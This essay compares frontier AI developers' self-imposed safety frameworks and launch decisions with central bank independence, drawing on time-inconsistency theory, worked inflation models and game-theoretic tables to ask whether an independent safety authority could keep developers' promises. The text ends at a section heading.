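# Central bank independence as a model for delegating AI safety decisions

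## What AI developers promise, and why central banks are offered as a comparison

Frontier AI developers train general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of what any existing model can do. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their models write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. The developers accept that the same abilities could help an amateur build a biological weapon or let a model break into well-defended computer systems. Since 2023, many of them have published safety frameworks, which are policies stating what safeguards a model's capabilities require before the developer trains it further or releases it.

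The core of a safety framework is a conditional promise, which the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, explained in a 2024 primer on "if-then commitments". If a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and will delay release, or even further training, until it does. In the primer's main example, the trigger is a model that could help a malicious amateur make and release a catastrophic weapon. The developer could offer such a model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice, and could store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. People who think the danger is close and people who think it is fanciful can both accept this commitment, since the doubters expect that no model will ever have the capability that triggers it.

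*Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025) traces the first version of the idea to METR in early 2023. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Painter is its policy director. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish such policies. Four more joined later, and twelve companies had published theirs by the time of the survey. Anthropic calls its policy a "voluntary framework".

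OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a fairly detailed example of such promises. OpenAI tracks three areas and defines two thresholds for each: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI systems to speed up AI research. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI promises not to release such a model without safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it creates a route to severe harm that has no ready precedent. In that case, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

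### How a model reaches its launch

A launch decision is the decision to release a model to users or to use it widely inside the company that developed it. Suppose a developer has trained a model called Kestrel and expects a rival to release something similar within the month. Before Kestrel launches, several people will have a chance to loosen the safety framework, which means changing or interpreting it in a way that lets the developer proceed with weaker safeguards than it had promised. The steps below come from OpenAI's 2025 framework.

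The framework covers every new frontier model meant for release, but it normally covers an incremental update to an older model only if the update's capabilities have jumped unexpectedly. A product team in a hurry therefore has a reason to describe Kestrel as an update. In doubtful cases, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's own leaders, makes the final decision on whether the framework applies.

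Next the developer tests what Kestrel can do. Some tests probe whether the model can troubleshoot the laboratory work behind a biological weapon, and staff decide in advance what score would suggest that it has reached a threshold. The group weighs the score with other evidence and makes what OpenAI calls a "holistic judgment", which leaves it a lot of discretion. The Carnegie Endowment points out that a model that fails a dangerous task may succeed with a different prompt, some extra training or better tools. A failure therefore means little unless skilled people have spent time trying to make the model succeed, and a developer that cuts this time short weakens its promise even if the wording stays the same. Painter adds that too few technically skilled outsiders check the published results, and that companies easily slip into describing an exploration of a model's abilities when the policy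 needs evidence of an upper limit. To show a limit, testers would have to give Kestrel harder and harder tasks until it failed.

Suppose Kestrel crosses the High threshold for biology. Staff then write a safeguards report covering how harm could occur, the defences against each route to harm, how well those defences work and how much risk remains. Deciding whether the remaining risk is small enough again takes judgement, because "sufficiently minimize" specifies no number. Good defences are also expensive, so a manager who can find a lighter safeguard sufficient saves money. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring of its most capable models requires roughly 20% more computing. Painter recounts hearing that a start-up of thirty people might have to stop its research to meet the stricter security levels.

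The advisory group reads the report and can recommend release, ask for more evidence or find the safeguards inadequate, but it cannot block Kestrel's release. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. The same leadership appoints the group's members to one-year terms and may decide without the group's participation. Commercial pressure is probably greatest at this point, because the person deciding also answers for revenue and for the rival's head start. The framework also lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, stays more protective than that developer and judges that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk.

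OpenAI's board can reverse the chief executive's decision. Its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports, but much of what the committee knows comes from the people it oversees. According to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, company leadership briefs the committee on safety evaluations for major releases. Similarly, under Anthropic's 2024 policy, as described in *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decided first. They then shared the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in Anthropic's governance, before going ahead.

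A developer has already spent most of the money for a model by launch day, and OpenAI has begun to place some checks earlier. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns through rewarded trial and error. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. Early reviews have the advantage of taking place before customers are waiting, but each added review is another occasion on which someone may want to interpret the rules leniently.

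How often that happens is in dispute. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general alleges a culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety. No court has upheld that allegation. OpenAI points to GPT‑6.1 Astra, which it held back because the model needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. The two accounts are compatible, because the same rules that let leaders hold one model back also let them release the next one.

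### What a central bank decides, and in what sense it is independent

A central bank manages a country's money, mainly by setting a short-term interest rate. A higher rate makes borrowing more expensive, which reduces spending and slows the rise in prices, though some output and jobs are usually lost for a while. Money and Banking's *A Primer on Central Bank Independence* (2015) points out that a central bank that means to keep inflation low must raise rates promptly when inflation rises, and that the public will sometimes hate it for doing so. A government facing an election would therefore prefer to delay the increase.

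Economists call the underlying problem time inconsistency. A plan that is best for its maker when announced stops being best once others have acted on it. *Resisting the Siren Song of Easy Money* (Kovner, 2026) describes the usual remedy, in which politicians who know they cannot bind their future conduct hand the decision to an institution insulated from short-term pressure.

The comparison is attractive for AI because a developer promises strong safeguards while the dangerous model is hypothetical and the promise is easy to make, but has to keep that promise once the model exists, customers are waiting and a rival has set a release date. However, no published work seems to apply the whole monetary model to AI safety. The parallel is a conjecture and may hold only in part.

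Debelle and Fischer's *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be* (1994) distinguishes two kinds of independence. A central bank has goal independence when it may set the final aims of policy, for example by deciding that steady output matters more than steady prices. It has instrument independence when it may choose how to reach its aims. The paper's example of a bank with only instrument independence is the Reserve Bank of New Zealand, whose goals were fixed precisely by a contract with the government. A bank ordered to make the money supply grow at a given rate would have neither kind of independence, except over some technical details.

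Debelle and Fischer wanted central banks to have a clear mandate and to answer for their results, and they did not think more independence was always better. They argued that society should not leave the choice between deeper recessions and less stable inflation to officials isolated from politics. Debelle still held in 2017, in the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Central Bank Independence in Retrospect*, that central banks should be free to choose their instruments but not their goals. Adam Posen, in a paper for the IMF, restates the argument that elected officials should set the goals, and adds that they should reset them when circumstances demand it.

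For AI, the goal would be the standard for how much risk of severe harm is tolerable and which capabilities call for which safeguards. The instrument would be the power to judge whether Kestrel, with its safeguards, meets that standard and to act on that judgement. At OpenAI, the leadership makes the final decision on both, subject to the board, because under the 2025 framework a proposed amendment goes through the same process as a launch. A safety authority is a person or body, inside or outside a developer, with a say over launch decisions or changes to the safety framework. Under the New Zealand model, it could take over the decision about Kestrel while leaving the standard to others. In New Zealand, an elected government set the goal. If a developer writes its own standard, an independent body inside it could faithfully apply a standard that the public would never have chosen.

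### Three ways to protect a promise

Entrenchment protects a promise by making its text hard to amend. A legislature might fix the growth of the money supply by law, and a developer might bind itself to wait a year before any weaker threshold takes effect. Debelle and Fischer point out that economists first used time inconsistency to argue for a rule like this, and that such a rule needs only technicians to carry it out, not an independent central bank. The drawback is that whoever writes the rule has to foresee the circumstances in which it will apply.

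Reputation gives someone a reason to keep an inconvenient promise, because breaking it would make their next promise less believable. Delegation gives the decision to someone who does not face the same temptation. Real institutions tend to mix these methods. Debelle and Fischer, for example, credit the standing of the Bundesbank, the German central bank, to both its independence and its consistent conduct against inflation. Kovner's illustration also mixes them. Odysseus orders his crew to tie him to the mast so that he cannot steer towards the sirens. The rope would have done little good if the crew had untied him when he asked, but in Homer they have wax in their ears and cannot hear the sirens.

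AI developers' safety frameworks are mostly commitments that the developers impose on themselves and can easily change. OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) both call theirs a "living document". Anthropic issued eight versions between September 2023 and May 2026, including a complete rewrite in February 2026, and METR's *Published company policies* lists a ninth. Frequent revisions don't prove that the commitments are getting weaker. One of the 2026 versions gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to approve Anthropic's choice of external reviewers, which if anything makes the framework stricter.

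The same people write, interpret and amend a developer's safety policy, which is a problem even when they behave well. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had completed a round of tests three days later than the three-month interval in its policy allowed. It also reported replacing some tests named in the policy, although one could read an ambiguous passage as requiring an amendment first. The new policy resolved the ambiguity and lengthened the interval to six months because, Anthropic argued, rushing makes tests worse. Anthropic disclosed all this itself, judged the risk minimal and gave sensible reasons. Still, it had set the requirement, missed it, assessed how serious the miss was and then relaxed the requirement. If the breach were larger and a launch were at stake, an outsider would have little means of telling whether a similar explanation was sound or merely convenient.

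OpenAI faced a harder version of the problem in 2026. Its 2025 framework did not specify safeguards for Critical models, and said OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached that level. In August 2026, Constantin reported, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework after concluding that its upcoming model Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cyber capability. OpenAI did not simply loosen its commitments, since it had paused work on Astra and made the costly new monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs. But it was now writing the standard with a particular model in mind, and it had commercial reasons to want that model to pass.

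Making the text rigid would fix this, but tests for dangerous capabilities are new and often poor, and a developer that had entrenched its 2023 thresholds would be stuck with them. A flexible text is still useful. Painter has seen companies hire and spend more on security once they have one, because managers realise that missing safeguards could delay a product. The text probably helps most early on, when complying means recruiting people, and least in the final weeks, when it means losing a launch.

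The comparison raises two questions. The first is whether developers' safety promises suffer from the same time inconsistency as promises of low inflation. The second is whether, if they do, an independent safety authority, inside or outside the developer, could resist pressure to loosen them before a launch. Evidence that developers change their minds is not enough to show time inconsistency. A developer that relaxes a safeguard because it has learned that the danger was smaller than it feared is correcting an error, and preventing it from doing so would do harm.

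The tests for the second are more practical. The authority must be free of the temptation it is there to resist, and a safety officer whose wealth is in the company's shares probably is not. It needs the power to delay a launch, and it must still have that power after using it. Kovner notes that the Federal Reserve took decades to turn its legal independence into independence in practice. The authority must be able to respond to emergencies and new evidence without giving everyone else a way around the rules. Someone with a legitimate claim to do so must set its goal and be able to hold it accountable. Outsiders must also be able to tell whether it is doing its job, which is much easier for a central bank, whose results appear in published inflation figures, than for a body whose job is to prevent catastrophes.

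## Why a promise of low inflation is hard to keep

The theory behind independent central banks begins with Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), although the paper was not about independence. The two economists originally hoped to show that governments could plan economic policy with optimal control theory, a mathematical method for steering a system by choosing the best action at each moment, given its current state. They ended up arguing that the method was unsuitable for economic planning.

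The method works for a rocket, whose position depends only on what has already happened to it. A firm deciding whether to build a factory also thinks about the taxes it will pay in five years. If it has some idea how the government will set them, that future choice affects its investment today. A government that waits five years and then does whatever looks best cannot take this effect into account, because by then the firm has already decided whether to build. Kydland and Prescott therefore treat policy as a game against people who anticipate it. Their argument doesn't require people to predict policy perfectly, only to have a rough idea of how the government responds to events, for example that it tends to cut taxes in recessions.

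Economists distinguish commitment, in which a policymaker is bound in advance to a plan, from discretion, in which the policymaker chooses afresh at each date. Kydland and Prescott showed that discretion can leave everyone worse off than commitment, even though a policymaker with a free choice can always do what the plan would have required.

### Flood plains and patents

Kydland and Prescott's simplest example is a flood plain where the government would prefer that nobody lived. Suppose, with invented numbers, that houses there would be worth 50 to their owners, that floods would do 100 of damage to them, and that a levee to stop the floods would cost 80. If people were sure the government would never build the levee, they would stay away, because the damage would exceed the value of the houses. Once the houses are standing, however, spending 80 to prevent 100 of damage is worthwhile, and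 a government that cares about its citizens will do it. The owners foresee this and build. They gain 50, taxpayers pay 80, and the country ends up 30 worse off than if the plain had stayed empty. Kydland and Prescott note that a law against building houses there would prevent this. The law would restrain the citizens, so the government would never be tempted to build the levee.

The general argument needs only two periods. Let x₁ be what the public does first (building houses), p₂ the policy that the government chooses later (the levee), x₂ what the public does after that, and S the welfare of society. Under discretion, the government treats x₁ as history and chooses p₂ so that

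∂S/∂p₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂p₂) = 0.

This means that a little more levee would do no further good, counting its direct effect and its effect on what people do next. A government that could commit itself in advance would add another term to the left-hand side:

(∂x₁/∂p₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)].

The first factor is how much the expected levee encourages building, and the bracket is the effect of that building on society's welfare. Discretion gives the best result only if one of the two is zero, meaning that the public's early choices either don't depend on expected policy or don't affect welfare.

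Patents pose the same problem. Once someone has invented a new drug, the efficient policy is to let every manufacturer copy it, because from then on a patent only keeps the price up. But if inventors expected this, they would invent less. Kydland and Prescott point out that hardly anyone proposes cancelling existing patents to lower prices. People ask instead how long a patent should last, weighing the encouragement to inventors against the cost of the monopoly. Kydland and Prescott wanted economists to think about monetary policy the same way, comparing the effects of different rules and choosing a good one.

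Kydland and Prescott also simulated a government that adjusts a tax credit to steady business investment. The government estimates how firms invest and picks the policy that looks best on that estimate. Firms then respond to the new policy by investing differently, so the government makes a new estimate and chooses again. In one run, the first two rounds made the economy steadier, but performance then deteriorated, and the process settled on a policy clearly worse than leaving the credit alone. In another, the fluctuations grew with every round. These runs show only that such failures can happen, and the two economists said their models were far from a tested theory of economic fluctuations.

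### The inflation model, step by step

*A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model* (Barro and Gordon, 1981) developed Kydland and Prescott's short example about inflation into a fuller theory. The version below is a common simplification that uses output instead of unemployment and covers a single year.

The model starts from the idea that inflation raises output only when it comes as a surprise. The usual reason, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004) explains, is that firms and workers agree wages in advance. If they expect stable prices and prices then rise by 2%, labour has become cheaper in real terms and firms hire more of it. If they had expected the 2%, they would have added it to wages and hiring would not have changed. In symbols,

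y = π − πᵉ.

Here π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected when they agreed wages, and y is the percentage by which output exceeds its natural level, the level it reaches when inflation matches expectations.

The policymaker wants to make the following loss as small as possible:

L = ½[π² + λ(y − k)²].

The first term is the harm from inflation, which grows faster the further inflation is from zero. The second is the harm from missing the output target. Here k is how far above its natural level the policymaker would like output to be, and λ (lambda) is the weight on output relative to inflation. The ½ only simplifies the algebra. Barro and Gordon justify a target above the natural level by pointing to income taxes and unemployment benefits, which can lead people to work less than is best for society.

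Suppose λ = 0.5 and k = 2, so the policymaker wants output 2% above its natural level. If the policymaker promises zero inflation and keeps the promise, and the public believes it, then π, πᵉ and y are all zero. The loss is still ½ × 0.5 × 2² = 1.0, because output is 2% below the target.

Now suppose that the public believes the promise and has agreed wages on that basis, so πᵉ is fixed at zero. Output then equals π, and the loss becomes ½[π² + λ(π − k)²]. Its slope with respect to inflation is π + λ(π − k), which at zero inflation equals −λk, or −1. A little inflation therefore reduces the loss, since the first small rise in prices does almost no harm while the first bit of extra output is worth a good deal. The policymaker keeps going until the slope reaches zero, at

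π = λk/(1 + λ) = 1/1.5 ≈ 0.67.

Output also rises by 0.67, and the loss falls from 1.0 to 0.67. Breaking the promise pays.

The public can do this calculation too. For any level of expected inflation, the policymaker's best choice is

π = λ(k + πᵉ)/(1 + λ).

If people expect 0.67, the policymaker chooses 0.89, and if they expect 0.89, the policymaker chooses 0.96. People who understand the policymaker's position will not hold an expectation that they know the policymaker will exceed, so they have to find the level at which the best choice is exactly what they expected. Setting πᵉ equal to π gives

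π = λk = 1, and y = 0.

Inflation is now 1%, as everyone expected, and output is no higher than if the promise had been kept. The loss is ½[1² + 0.5 × 2²] = 1.5. Economists call the extra inflation, λk, the inflation bias.

| | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Output above natural level | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public believes the promise, policymaker breaks it | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
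| Public believes the promise, policymaker keeps it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Public foresees the inflation | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Public expects inflation, policymaker delivers none | 1 | 0 | −1 | 2.25 |

The last row shows why a policymaker who has lost the public's trust cannot easily fix the problem by holding prices steady. Wages already include 1% inflation, so steady prices would make labour too expensive and cause a recession. Given what people expect, 1% inflation is the policymaker's best choice. Barro and Gordon compare urging such a policymaker to keep prices stable with advising firms to produce more from the same inputs. They think economists can be more useful by improving the institutions that make the decision.

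A policymaker who cares more about jobs gets a worse result. If λ rises from 0.5 to 1, inflation under discretion doubles to 2% and output doesn't change. Barro and Gordon also concluded that inflation should rise when the natural rate of unemployment rises, because the temptation to inflate is then stronger. They thought this might help explain US inflation in the 1970s, when economists generally believed the natural rate had risen.

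The ranking of the first three rows does not depend on the exact form of the loss. In *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, Barro and Gordon (1983) used a simpler function, in which each extra point of surprise inflation brings the same benefit, and found the same order: cheating gives the smallest loss, keeping the rule the next smallest, and discretion the largest. They call the gain from cheating the temptation. In the example here it is 1.0 − 0.67, or about 0.33. They also consider a policymaker who faces the same public again and may refrain from cheating to protect a reputation, which a one-year model leaves out.

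### Neither foolish nor dishonest

In the model, the policymaker can sincerely intend zero inflation when announcing it, since zero is the best plan available at that date. Kydland and Prescott say that policymakers should not have discretion, but not because they are "stupid or evil". Policymakers in the model consider every later consequence of what they do, but they cannot influence wages that people have already agreed.

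The policymaker's preferences don't change either. Earlier economists had studied people who abandon a plan because their tastes change, like someone who resolves to save and then prefers to spend. Chari (1988), in *Time Consistency and Optimal Policy Design*, stresses that tastes stay fixed in the newer theory and that the problem comes from having more than one decision-maker. In his example, a government that wants only what its citizens want promises low taxes on capital so that people will invest. Once they have invested, taxing that capital heavily can't discourage the investment, and it lets the government cut taxes on labour. In Chari's one-period model, people who foresee this save nothing, so taxes on labour have to raise all the revenue.

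The policymaker has also learned nothing new since making the promise. In the model, the harm from inflation and the benefits of output have not changed, so breaking the promise does not correct an error.

People who all want the same thing can still end up with something none of them wants. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, argues that their interests are less aligned than they seem, because the households are alike but each acts for itself. On the flood plain, each owner gets the benefit of a house but shares the cost of the levee with everyone else. With inflation, each worker would gain if all the others failed to see it coming, because firms would produce more and goods would be cheaper, but each has every reason to protect his or her own wage. The public therefore cannot simply agree to believe a promise that it knows the policymaker will want to break.

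### Whether central bankers feel the temptation

The main objection, raised by Alan Blinder and Bennett McCallum, is that central bankers need not aim for output above its natural level. An official who knows that surprise inflation brings no lasting gain can choose to aim for the natural level. In *What Central Bankers Could Learn from Academics* (1997), Blinder drew on his experience on the Federal Reserve's Board to urge academics to pay more attention to how monetary policy works in practice.

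In the model, this means setting k to zero. The inflation bias, λk, then disappears, and a policymaker with complete discretion delivers zero inflation. Barro and Gordon themselves noted that the bias arises only if the policymaker wants unemployment below its natural rate. Much of the later academic work on monetary policy assumes that the policymaker targets the natural level. If real central bankers do the same, they don't have the inflation bias that the model describes.

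The usual reply is that governments feel the temptation and pass it on to central banks by pressuring them. In *Central bank independence*, Bundesbank president Nagel (2026) argues that many central banks failed to control inflation in the 1970s because they were vulnerable to political pressure. He also describes research by Bundesbank economists Ivan Frankovic and Sören Karau on President Trump's attacks on the Federal Reserve since early 2025. They measured how markets moved around Trump's social media posts and selected press reports. When the pressure rose, yields on US government bonds fell, which suggests that investors expected lower interest rates. Share prices and the dollar also fell, and gold rose.

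This is good evidence that governments press for easier money and that investors take the pressure seriously. It is weaker evidence for the inflation bias, because Frankovic and Karau found no rise in expected inflation, and market measures of it fell slightly, if anything. Nagel attributes this to worries about growth and American institutions outweighing fears of inflation. That may be right, but in the simple model, successful pressure would raise expected inflation.

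Governments also have a motive for surprise inflation that is unrelated to output, because it reduces the real value of their debt. Barro and Gordon's 1983 paper put the American public debt at around $1 trillion in 1981, so an unexpected 1% of inflation would have cut its real value by about $10 billion. The Federal Reserve earned only about $8 billion that year from creating money. A finance ministry could therefore favour surprise inflation even if every central bank official was content with the natural level of output.

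The reply still implies a temptation to inflate, but gives a different reason for it. Kydland and Prescott claimed that even a benevolent policymaker does badly under discretion. One could object to a government pressuring its central bank before an election without any theory of time inconsistency. Stokey suspects that many of the biggest policy blunders come from incompetence or pressure by special interests, and suggests that the inflation of the 1970s may have resulted from well-intentioned but misguided policy. The Royal Swedish Academy, which awarded Kydland and Prescott the Nobel prize in economics, thought their theory helped explain why governments in that decade repeatedly promised to beat inflation and failed. Both explanations fit the high inflation and broken promises of the 1970s, so the episode alone cannot show which is correct.

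Blinder's experience can be reconciled with the model. He worked at a central bank that already had considerable protection from the government, and officials there may well have had no wish to surprise anyone. The bias then depends on the k of whoever makes the decision. If the government has a positive k and the central bank does not, giving the decision to the central bank removes the bias. Barro and Gordon remark in a footnote that the outcome may improve when an agent's preferences differ from society's.

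### What the result depends on

The argument depends mainly on three premises. The first is temptation, meaning that breaking the promise would bring a real gain once people have acted on it. When k is zero, there is no such gain. One remedy is therefore to shrink the gain. Barro and Gordon consider government bonds whose value rises with prices, so that surprise inflation no longer reduces the debt. They add that such bonds might also make inflation less harmful, which would make the government more willing to allow it, so the net effect is uncertain.

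For the promise to be hard to keep, people must also rely on it before the policymaker acts. If firms and workers could renegotiate wages the moment prices changed, surprise inflation would never raise output, and even a policymaker with a high k would choose zero inflation. Stokey adds that people's choices must affect others as well as themselves. If each owner on the flood plain had to pay for the levee protecting their own house, nobody would build there unless the house was worth the cost.

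Finally, the problem arises only if no outsider can enforce the promise. If a court could hold the policymaker to zero inflation, the public would believe the promise and the loss would be 1.0. Kydland and Prescott suggested a similar constraint, in which Congress would legislate simple rules for monetary and fiscal policy so that any departure was obvious. Changes to the rules would take effect only after two years, except perhaps in emergencies. By then most people would have had time to adjust their contracts, so a change could no longer surprise them.

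A legislature can also repeal its own rules, including a rule about delay. Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* illustrates this with laws that forbid governments from rescuing failing banks. In a crisis, when the alternative looks like a depression, legislators will pass a new law, as Congress did in 2008 when it created a fund to support the financial system. Large banks know this and take more risk. Money and Banking proposes requiring banks to hold enough capital, and planning for their failure, so that refusing a rescue would no longer mean disaster. The promise not to rescue banks would still be unenforceable, but the government would have much less reason to break it.

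## Whether launch decisions have the same structure

A promise of low inflation is hard to keep because policymakers gain by breaking it, people have already relied on it, and no outsider can enforce it. Safety frameworks are also hard for outsiders to enforce. California and New York have passed laws requiring developers to publish and follow a framework, but Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, points out that developers still decide what the framework says and can weaken it when it becomes inconvenient. It is less obvious that anyone relies on these promises, or that developers gain by breaking them. A developer may also loosen its framework for reasons unrelated to time inconsistency.

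### Who relies on a safety promise

Governments may rely on a safety promise when they hold back from legislating, much as workers rely on a promise of low inflation when they agree wages. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalls that safety frameworks appeared in 2023, when the prospects for strict regulation were roughly at their peak. A legislature that decided to wait then may not get the same chance again. Karnofsky worked with METR on the original idea and later led Anthropic's rewrite of its own framework, so he has firsthand knowledge but is hardly neutral.

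It is hard to show that any government waited because it believed developers' promises. Anthropic attributes slow government action to a political shift towards competitiveness and economic growth. If that is right, Congress would probably have done little regardless of what developers promised, so it did not rely on their promises.

The evidence is better for staff. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that many recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice, and that customers sometimes respond the same way. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote under Karnofsky's post that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the framework bound the company to the mast. People who take a job or drop an objection because of such assurances cannot recover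 the intervening years if they later reverse that decision.

Rivals rely on a promise if they spend money on safeguards or delay a model because they expect others to do the same. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund count eleven companies that adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic, and worry that some will weaken theirs now that Anthropic has changed its own. Williams and Freund had thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever pause. People don't rely on a promise they expect to be broken, just as workers who expect inflation ask for higher wages.

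Investors may rely on a promise and also press the developer to break it. Some may prefer a careful developer because a disaster would ruin their investment. But Gallagher cites a 2024 argument by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that the investors and computing suppliers behind billion-dollar training runs will not tolerate commitments that reduce their returns.

### A promise made to a government

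Suppose a government can either trust the safety framework of Kestrel's developer or regulate the developer. Regulation protects the public fairly well but is clumsy and expensive for everyone. If the government trusts the developer, the developer later chooses whether to keep the promises in its framework or loosen them. The payoffs below are invented, and higher numbers are better.

| | Developer's payoff | Government's payoff |
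|---|---|---|
| Government trusts, developer keeps its promise | 3 | 3 |
| Government trusts, developer loosens | 4 | 0 |
| Government regulates | 2 | 2 |

If the government trusts the developer, the developer gets 4 from loosening and 3 from keeping its promise, so it loosens. The government foresees this and regulates, because it would get 0 from trusting the developer and 2 from regulating. Both end up with 2, although both would have had 3 if the government had trusted the developer and the developer had kept its promise. This is the same time inconsistency as in the monetary model. If the developer could bind itself before the government chose, its payoff would rise from 2 to 3, so it should want to give up the freedom to loosen.

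The binding can be imperfect and still work. If the government thinks the developer will keep its promise with probability p, trusting is worth 3p to the government and regulating is worth 2, so it should trust when p is above two-thirds. A safety authority that held firm three times out of four would therefore be enough for the government to trust the developer, but one that held firm half the time would not change its choice.

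The result also depends on the government being able and willing to regulate. If it isn't, the developer gets 4 by loosening and gains nothing by binding itself. Anthropic's account of American politics suggests that developers may be close to that position at the federal level. Unlike workers with a fixed wage, a government can also trust first and pass a law when the developer loosens. If it can do that quickly, it loses little from misplaced trust and the developer's gain doesn't last.

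### A promise kept against a rival

Competition can make a developer loosen even if nobody has relied on its promise. In the next table, two developers choose at the same time. The first number in each pair is the payoff to Kestrel's developer, and the second is its rival's.

| | Rival keeps its promise | Rival loosens |
|---|---|---|
| Kestrel's developer keeps its promise | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Kestrel's developer loosens | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

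Kestrel's developer gains by loosening whatever the rival does. It gets 4 rather than 3 if the rival doesn't loosen, and 1 rather than 0 if the rival does. The rival reasons in the same way, so both loosen and get 1, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Two developers that had never promised anything would face the same choice between strong and weak safeguards, and would choose the weak ones.

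Binding only one developer makes that developer worse off when it has a rival. Suppose Kestrel's developer hands its launch decision to an incorruptible safety authority, which holds the model back. Such an authority would have solved the problem with the government, but it makes the problem with the rival worse, because the rival launches anyway. Kestrel's developer falls from 1 to 0, the rival rises from 1 to 4, and the public is still exposed to the rival's weak safeguards.

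If both developers delegate to such authorities, each gets 3. Each would still do better by being the only one to refuse, so a law or an enforceable agreement probably has to make both delegate. Alternatively, a single authority's mandate can be to keep the promise only if the rival does. If the rival knows this, it can no longer get 4 by loosening alone and has to choose between 3 and 1. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes unilateral from multilateral commitments and unconditional from conditional ones, and lists delegation among the devices for making them.

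A matching mandate works only if the authority can see what the rival is doing. Karnofsky objects that a developer has great difficulty knowing its competitors' safeguards, or even the capabilities of models they use only internally. He also rejects the prisoner's dilemma as a description of AI development, because some companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause as an opportunity. That is consistent with the table, where the rival does best when only Kestrel's developer holds back. His objection holds only if some rivals would rather race than have everyone hold back. If the rival got 2 when both loosened and only 1 when both kept their promises, a matching authority would not deter it.

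### When it pays to appoint someone with different aims

Economists have studied a related question in ordinary markets, called strategic delegation. *Delegation and the Theory of the Firm* (Vickers, 1985) and *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) showed that an owner who cares only about profit may earn more by appointing a manager who cares about something else, because rivals can see what the manager cares about and respond to it.

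Suppose two firms sell the same product, and the profit on each unit is 30 minus their total output. If both owners maximise profit, each firm makes 10 units and earns 100. If one owner instead pays its manager partly for sales, the manager produces more, and the rival cuts back because the price has fallen. With the best such contract, the first firm makes 15 units and earns 112.5, while the rival makes 7.5 and earns about 56. But the rival's owner can use the same kind of contract. If both do, each firm makes 12 units and earns 72, less than the 100 each would have earned if neither had delegated.

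The best manager in this example is an aggressive one, because the rival retreats. But when firms with somewhat different products compete on price, a manager reluctant to cut prices encourages the rival to keep its prices high too, and both owners gain. Similarly, a cautious safety authority would help its own developer if rivals responded by slowing down too. If they instead rushed to win the customers who are waiting, caution would harm the developer, and the theory would favour appointing someone less cautious than the chief executive. Rivals also have to see the appointment and believe that it will last. They have no reason to change their plans if the chief executive can privately overrule the head of safety.

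### What models of release races add

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), a preliminary paper that has not been peer reviewed, models the race more directly. Two firms each develop an AI model that becomes better and safer with time, though more slowly as it improves. The firm that releases first takes more than half the market, and both firms prefer earlier profits to later ones.

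In Qi's numerical example, the first firm to release gets 70% of the market. A developer with no rival would release at time 2.40, and the best date for society is 2.64. With a rival, the release date falls to 0.38. Non-binding announcements of later dates don't change this. Credible commitments would allow both firms to wait until 2.40, which gives society almost all the benefit of the best possible date. Cooperation is easier when the firms are patient and being first matters less. More competitors make the race worse.

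Qi assumes that commitments can be credible, meaning that outsiders can observe them and a firm is punished for breaking them, but does not say who would punish a real developer. The model also has little to do with time inconsistency, because a developer without a rival waits almost as long as society would like, and nobody has to trust it beforehand.

Qi concludes that both firms release at time 0.38, though this looks doubtful on the paper's own figures. A firm that released then and shared the market would earn about 0.15, but it could earn about 0.21 by letting its rival go first and waiting until 2.40. The pressure to be first would remain, but the model seems to predict one early release and one late one. This weakens Qi's claim that the model explains why several companies launched AI models within days of each other in November 2025.

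Qi also finds that a compulsory waiting period can backfire. If developers have to stop improving a model once they submit it for review, they will submit it earlier to avoid falling behind competitors, and the public will get a worse model on the same day it would have been released without the wait. A minimum quality standard avoids this, as does letting developers keep improving the model during the wait. The earlier formal models Qi mentions are mostly about whether developers choose safe or unsafe methods, and one treats AI safety as a shared resource that each developer has reason to overuse.

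### Learning something, or wanting something else

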